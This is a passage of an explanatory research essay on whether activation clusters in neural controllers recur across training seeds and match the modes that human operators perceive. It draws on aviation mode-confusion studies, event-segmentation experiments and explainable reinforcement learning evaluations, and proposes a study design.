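More recently, Li and colleagues suggested that agents trained on the same physical task should develop memories with similar geometry, because each network's memory reflects the geometry of the possible behaviours. They cite a 2023 study by Safaie and colleagues, which found similar patterns of neural activity in different animals making similar movements. Their own analysis compares each network's memory with its behaviour but does not compare memories across networks.

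The second kind of similarity doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a signal in each of two networks has a correlation of 0.7 with route length. Route length then explains 49% of the variance in each signal (0.7 squared), and the rest can differ so much that the two signals are uncorrelated. The 2019 results also suggest caution, since the geometry differed between architectures that had all learned the task.

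### Tests across training seeds

No published study seems to have clustered the activations of several separately trained controllers and measured how well the clusters match. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It starts with an already trained diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions. A second network, the steering policy, chooses the noise based on the situation and a code. As in DIAYN, training rewards the steering policy if a classifier can tell the codes apart.

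The researchers trained steering policies with three seeds for ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot that could walk to any of four goals. They ran 1,024 episodes with each, using the same sequence of codes every time, and compared which goal the robot reached.

| Steering policies | Adjusted Rand index | NMI | Codes that usually lead to the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
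| 1 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 50% |

Policies 1 and 2 divided the episodes into the same groups, but each code led to a different goal under policy 2 than under policy 1. The old labels may therefore be wrong after retraining, even if the agreement index is perfect.

The third policy used two codes for the same goal and never went to one of the other goals. Merging two of four equally common codes gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.71 and an NMI of 0.86, close to the reported values, so this merger explains nearly all of the drop in the index. The groupings are nested, as in the example with 12 time steps, but here the difference matters because the robot has lost one of its behaviours.

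The same thing happened in a simpler task, in which a point moves to one of four goals. Even with four codes, one for each goal, two versions of the method each found only three goals. With eight codes, one version found all four, while the other averaged 2.33. The researchers explain that the classifier can treat slightly different states near one goal as separate modes.

This test addresses recurrence only indirectly. The researchers knew the four goals in advance and labelled each episode by a rule, so they didn't have to match clusters of unknown meaning. The seeds were also for the steering policies, while the walking controller underneath stayed frozen and was apparently the same each time. If so, the experiment shows how repeatable the search for modes is, but not whether separately trained controllers share them.

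Some evidence on whether clusters recur across training runs comes from behaviour alone. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares several kinds of policy on a low-cost robot arm and separates variation between training seeds from variation between repeated tests of the same network. For SmolVLA, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, four networks trained on the same 50 demonstrations succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts. If all four had the same success rate, a spread at least this wide would occur in about 2% of such experiments.

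The networks differed mainly in whether the arm started to move. The demonstrations began with an idle period, and some networks seem to have learned to imitate it more strongly than others. "Waiting" is therefore a plausible mode that training randomness can strengthen or weaken, though nobody has tested whether these networks apply a different rule to the same image when they are stuck.

The results varied with the kind of policy. For ACT, another method of learning from demonstrations, networks trained from different seeds differed no more than repeated tests of one network would. Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable, both between seeds and between repeated tests of the same network, but there were only two seeds for each amount of data. A finding about whether seeds matter may therefore hold for only one type of controller.

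A proper test would need perhaps ten networks trained by the same recipe. Researchers would cluster each network's activations on a shared set of recordings and publish how well the clusters agree between every pair of networks, with an untrained network as a control. They would then load hidden states from matching clusters into each network and check whether the networks respond in the same way. If late braking appeared in three of the ten, the manufacturer would know to test every new network for it before release.

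## Whether the clusters match the modes operators perceive

A late-braking cluster could appear in every network a manufacturer trains and still be no use to a driver who can't tell when the car is in it. Airline pilots also have trouble telling which mode the autopilot is in, even though engineers have listed the modes and the display shows the active one.

In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), 12 airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches with the autopilot in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter switched the autopilot to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, and the aircraft sank quickly below its intended path. Ten of the pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly.

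Other researchers tested pilots' knowledge of a whole flight management system. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour scenario from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had flown the 737 on regular routes, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route.

The pilots did much worse when the researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which controls engine power, switched on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttle levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Pulling the levers back therefore has different results in the two modes, and 16 of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Later, the researchers cut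 the radio signal that guides the final descent, which made some indicators vanish from the display the pilots were watching. Some pilots took several minutes to notice.

Some pilots could recite facts about the system but couldn't apply them in flight. Putting a cluster's name on a car's dashboard would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the driver also has to notice when the name changes and know what the car will do differently.

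### Running two models side by side

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to search for mode confusion before anyone uses a machine. The analyst writes one model of the machine and another of what the user believes about it. Both models start in matching states and receive the same events, and the analyst follows every possible sequence to check whether their states can stop matching. The method also looks for mode changes that the user's model omits or wrongly includes.

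The driver from the first section distinguishes a "day car" from a "night car". She expects the car to brake early by day and late by night, but its braking depends on recent traffic. Each pair in the table gives the car's braking first and her expectation second, and a dash means nothing changes.

| Car / driver | Ten empty minutes | Traffic | Dusk | Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early / early | Late / early | – | Early / late | – |
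| Late / early | – | Early / early | Late / late | – |
| Early / late | Late / late | – | – | Early / early |
| Late / late | – | Early / late | – | Late / early |

Starting from the matching state in the first row, ten minutes of empty road in daylight lead to "late / early", where the driver expects the car to brake 25 metres sooner than it will. "Early / late" is also a mismatch, but there the car only brakes sooner than she expects. A driver whose expectations changed with the same two events as the car's braking would always be in one of the two matching states.

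To use this method on a neural controller, the analyst would have to build the machine model from clusters. The driver's model changes state in response to events, but the transition graphs in the earlier sections don't show which event caused each change, so the analyst would first have to work out which events trigger each transition.

Merging states also causes errors. Suppose the car returns to early braking only after meeting three vehicles, and a single "late" cluster covers the states after zero, one and two vehicles. In the resulting graph, meeting a vehicle appears to move the car from "late" to "early" at random, one time in three. A driver who correctly counts to three would seem to be at risk of confusion, because the graph shows that the car can return to early braking after the first vehicle.

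The labels have to be very reliable too. At ten time steps a second, an hour's log has 36,000 steps. If 1% of the labels are wrong, mostly in isolation, the log contains roughly 700 false transitions, and the search will treat each type as a possible route to confusion. Pruning the graph would remove many of them, but it could also remove evidence of danger. If a car entered a rare emergency mode on 5% of its exits from normal driving, the Atari study's cut-off of 0.1 would delete that transition, and the search might wrongly report that the car is safe.

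### What a match would mean

Comparing clusters with the modes operators perceive requires checking both whether the controller responds differently in two clusters and whether operators can tell those clusters apart.

| | Operator can tell the clusters apart | Operator can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller responds differently** | A useful distinction, such as "sluggish after the motorway" | Dangerous, as with late braking while the road is still empty |
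| **Controller responds in the same way** | Usually harmless, as with town and motorway driving under one braking rule | No name needed |

The top right cell contains differences that matter but that operators don't see, which is where mode confusion starts. Finding these differences is the best reason to look for modes in a network, and clustering would add little if operators could already see them all. The bottom right cell contains borders that an algorithm drew but that nobody needs to know about. The bottom left cell can cause trouble if a label makes people expect a difference that doesn't exist. For example, a driver who sees "town" and "motorway" on the dashboard might reasonably assume that the car brakes by different rules in each.

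High agreement between clusters and operators' labels therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose an operator labels 49 of 100 time steps as town and 51 as motorway. The clusters match these labels, except that two of the motorway steps, when the car is in its late-braking mode, form a separate cluster. The adjusted Rand index is 0.96, even though the late braking in those two steps could cause a crash. An analyst who merged the small cluster into the motorway cluster would raise the index to 1 but hide the late-braking mode.

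Clusters don't have to agree with the operator's labels to be useful, either. If they divide a drive into early-braking and late-braking stretches, and the operator calls all of it "normal driving", the index is exactly 0, but the clusters could still be very useful to her.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* criticises methods for simplifying a policy graph because they can merge states that a user considers different. If the policy follows one rule in both states, merging them loses no information about the rule, but the user may be unable to find the current situation on the graph.

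### How people divide what they watch

In a standard psychology method, participants watch a film and press a button whenever they perceive one event ending and another beginning. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes the usual scoring. Researchers divide the film into one-second bins, calculate the proportion of participants who marked a boundary in each bin, and correlate each person's marks with these proportions. They then rescale the correlation to between 0 and 1, because people who mark very many or very few boundaries can't reach the highest values.

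Suppose the proportions in a five-second film are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Marking only the second bin is the best possible single choice, so it scores 1, although its raw correlation is 0.91. Marking only the fourth bin gives a raw correlation of 0.18. The lowest possible raw correlation with one mark is −0.36, so the rescaled score for the fourth bin is $(0.18+0.36)/(0.91+0.36) \approx 0.43$.

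People agree fairly well, but far from perfectly, on where one event ends and the next begins. *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus* compared 14 younger adults with 14 older ones. Agreement was 0.73 among the younger adults, 0.69 among the older ones and 0.65 between the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Both groups did better on 12 boundaries that at least half of an earlier group had marked, finding 82% and 86% of them on average. A clustering that scored 0.65 against such observers would agree with them about as well as another person does, so it would be unfair to expect a score of 1.

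Some of the disagreement is about how finely to divide the film. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reviews evidence that when one group marks large units and another marks small ones, the large-unit boundaries line up with some of the small-unit boundaries. In its own data, independent raters also judged boundaries to be stronger when more people had marked them. A comparison with clusters should therefore give more weight to boundaries that many operators mark, and should check whether the smaller units fit inside the larger ones before treating a difference in the number of units as a disagreement.

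Experience can also change where people place boundaries, though not consistently. In *Expert Event Segmentation of Dance Is Genre-Specific and Primes Verbal Memory*, performers of Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, marked fewer boundaries in a Bharatanatyam piece than other dancers did, but only in the early viewings. Ballet dancers watching ballet showed no such difference from the other groups. So test engineers who have watched a robot for months may divide its behaviour differently from the people who will supervise it.

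These figures come from films of people, whose goals viewers usually understand, so agreement about an unfamiliar robot could easily be lower. Agreement also doesn't show that the observers are right. If 20 people watch the imaginary car on an empty road, probably none of them will mark a boundary when its braking rule changes.

### Predicting a policy from a summary

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have tested whether people can understand a policy from a short summary of it. One well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a video of the moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state by

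$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the best and worst actions in the agent's own estimates of future reward.

The HIGHLIGHTS developers trained three Pac-Man players for 200, 400 and 2,000 rounds, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. They showed 40 participants summaries of two players at a time, with five short clips per summary, and asked which player they would choose to play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. When choosing between the 400-round and 2,000-round players, participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

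Picking the better of two players doesn't require knowing what either will do next, and a HIGHLIGHTS video could leave out what a supervisor needs. The imaginary car loses little by choosing a poor action on an empty road, so those moments have low importance, and the video would show the meetings with lorries instead. In the Pac-Man study, each clip covered 40 time steps, with ten after the important moment. If the car's clips were the same length, at ten steps a second, the viewer would see about three seconds before the important moment. She might notice that the car sometimes brakes early and sometimes late, but she wouldn't see the ten minutes of empty road that explain the difference.

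CAPS, the method that groups states with a decision tree, was tested on a task closer to what an operator does. Its developers recruited 163 online workers and showed each one a single moment from Mountain Car, with one of three transition graphs or none. The workers had to find the current state on the graph, were told the correct state, and then had to predict the car's next action.

| Graph | Workers | Found the state | Predicted the action | Did both |
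|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The car in this version has three actions, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time. Without a graph, only one worker in 33 was right. People probably assumed the car should accelerate towards the goal, which shows that intuition can differ greatly from a trained policy.

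Topin and Veloso's graph groups states that the policy treats alike, but only one of 39 workers could find the current state on it. A grouping can reflect how the controller responds and still be unrecognisable to the person who has to use it.

With the Atari-style graph, seven of the 19 workers who found the state predicted the action correctly (37%), compared with 14 of the 26 who didn't find it (54%). The groups are too small for this difference to mean much, but there is no sign that workers who understood the clusters predicted better.

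CAPS did far better than the others, but it isn't clear that its clusters were the reason. Only its graph described each state in words, such as the car's position on the slope and its speed. Adding similar descriptions to the other two graphs would separate the effect of the clusters from that of the words. CAPS also takes the agent's actions into account when clustering and prints the likely actions on the graph, so a worker who has found the right place can read off the answer. This is useful for a label on a display, but it doesn't show that anyone has learned to predict the car without the graph. The developers also chose the three test moments by hand, from a task with no hidden memory.

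Graphs can also mislead people about how behaviours combine. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about teams of agents, using either side-by-side graphs of each agent or a new summary of the whole team. They did better on questions about coordination with the summary. The graphs highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks, but those sequences may not occur together. For example, two robots might each go to shelf 1 half the time, but never at the same time. Shelf 1 is the most likely destination for both, so a viewer would wrongly expect them to meet there.

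### How people work out what a robot will do

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two ways someone might predict what an agent will do in situations that a summary of its behaviour doesn't show. With inverse reinforcement learning, the person infers the agent's goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. With imitation, the person looks for the most similar example and expects the same action. In an experiment with human participants, people used different approaches in different contexts. The researchers also found that a summary can work better if it matches the approach people use.

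A driver who infers goals might conclude that the imaginary car brakes late to keep the ride smooth. One who relies on similar examples would expect it to behave as it did with the last lorry. Both would be wrong whenever the mode had changed since then, because neither approach accounts for the car's memory of traffic. To help either driver, a label would have to indicate that recent traffic affects the car's behaviour.

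Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked people to predict how a robot would move in grid worlds they hadn't seen before. In one task, the robot delivers a package and balances the penalty for crossing mud against the reward for passing a recharging station. Participants saw coloured shapes instead of mud and stations, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about either. Some had to correct demonstrations of wrong behaviour and explain their reasoning, and the results suggest that this helped them retain what they had learned about the policy. Participants who reasoned from the robot's goals made the best predictions.

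These robots followed policies computed from fixed reward functions rather than learned by neural networks. A person who learns such a robot's reward function can in principle predict everything it does. With a network that has modes, they would also have to keep track of which rule currently applies, so good results in the grid worlds may not hold for such networks.

More recent studies of learned controllers often ask participants about something other than the next action. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people in a university lobby watched a robot arm that had learned to put cans of soup on a shelf, and rated how useful various kinds of information would be in deciding whether to use the robot. Participants in the accompanying online study generally rated every kind as useful. But the Pac-Man results are a reason for caution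 about such ratings, since better summaries didn't always make people more confident.

In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos by matching each summary to a goal-directed, short-sighted or random agent. This measures whether people can identify an agent from a description. A test for modes would be harder, because participants would have to identify which part of a description applies to the same agent at a given moment.

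### Who named the clusters

No published study seems to have directly compared a neural controller's clusters with divisions made independently by the people who operate it. In the earlier cases, the researchers named the clusters.

The researchers usually started with a cluster of moments and looked for a name that suited it. An operator has to decide which cluster the present moment belongs to, usually without seeing any other examples. A name can fit a cluster well and still not help the operator do this. For example, "approaching the goal" may describe every moment in one cluster and half of those in another.

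### A study that would answer the question

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should test whether the controller's response changes at each cluster border, which determines the border's row in the two-by-two table. The rest of the study would need two separate groups of people.

About 20 operators would watch replays without seeing the clusters and press a key whenever they thought the controller had started to follow a different rule. If they were asked to mark "meaningful units" instead, they would probably mark changes of scenery. *The Hippocampal Film Editor* used 16 observers per film, subtracted 0.9 seconds from each key press to allow for reaction time, and merged marks that were within about two seconds of each other. The operators' marks could be processed the same way.

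The ceiling is the average agreement between each operator and the other 19. Each operator's own marks are left out of the group because, with only 20 people, they would noticeably raise the score. Researchers would likewise compare the cluster borders with the marks of 19 operators at a time. If operators average 0.60 and the clusters score 0.55, the clusters match the operators almost as well as another operator would. Researchers would get a baseline by shifting the cluster labels along the recording by random amounts.

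This test doesn't work on some of the clusters in the earlier sections. HalfCheetah changes cluster about every 0.05 seconds, so every one-second bin contains a border and the correlation is undefined. The researchers would have to merge the clusters into longer units, such as short and long strides, before testing whether operators perceive them.

A new group of participants would watch replays that stop just before the controller has to act, and predict its next action. For the imaginary car, the replay could stop when a stationary lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead, and participants would say whether the car will be braking by the time it is 50 metres from the lorry. The stops should come in pairs with the same speed and the same view, one from each braking mode, so that anyone who always gives the same answer is right half of the time.

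Participants would be divided at random into groups that see different displays:

- no label
- the cluster label
- a label based on the first group's marks
- the cluster label from a different part of the recording
- the number of minutes since the last traffic

The wrong-time label controls for the possibility that any label makes people pay more attention. The traffic clock tests whether cluster labels help people predict better than a clock does. If people predict equally well with the clock, a manufacturer should probably use the clock, because drivers already understand time in minutes.

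With 40 people per group and individual scores that vary by about 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is $15\sqrt{2/40} \approx 3.4$ points. A real improvement of ten points would be about three standard errors, so the study would probably detect it. The researchers should count the two types of error separately, since expecting early braking and getting late braking is much worse than the reverse. They should also record how confident people are in their answers, because people who are sure of a wrong answer are the least likely to intervene.

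Asking participants after each event which mode the car is in would show how their beliefs change. The researchers could turn these answers into a user model and run it alongside the car's model, as Degani and Heymann propose, to look for dangerous mismatches that didn't occur in the replays.

Paused replays are easier than real supervision because participants know from the pause when to think. A final test should therefore let the simulation run while participants supervise the car and do something else, as drivers tend to. The researchers would change the mode without warning, as in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment, and count how many participants noticed in time. A label that helps in paused replays but goes unnoticed in this test would be more useful to an accident investigator than to a driver.
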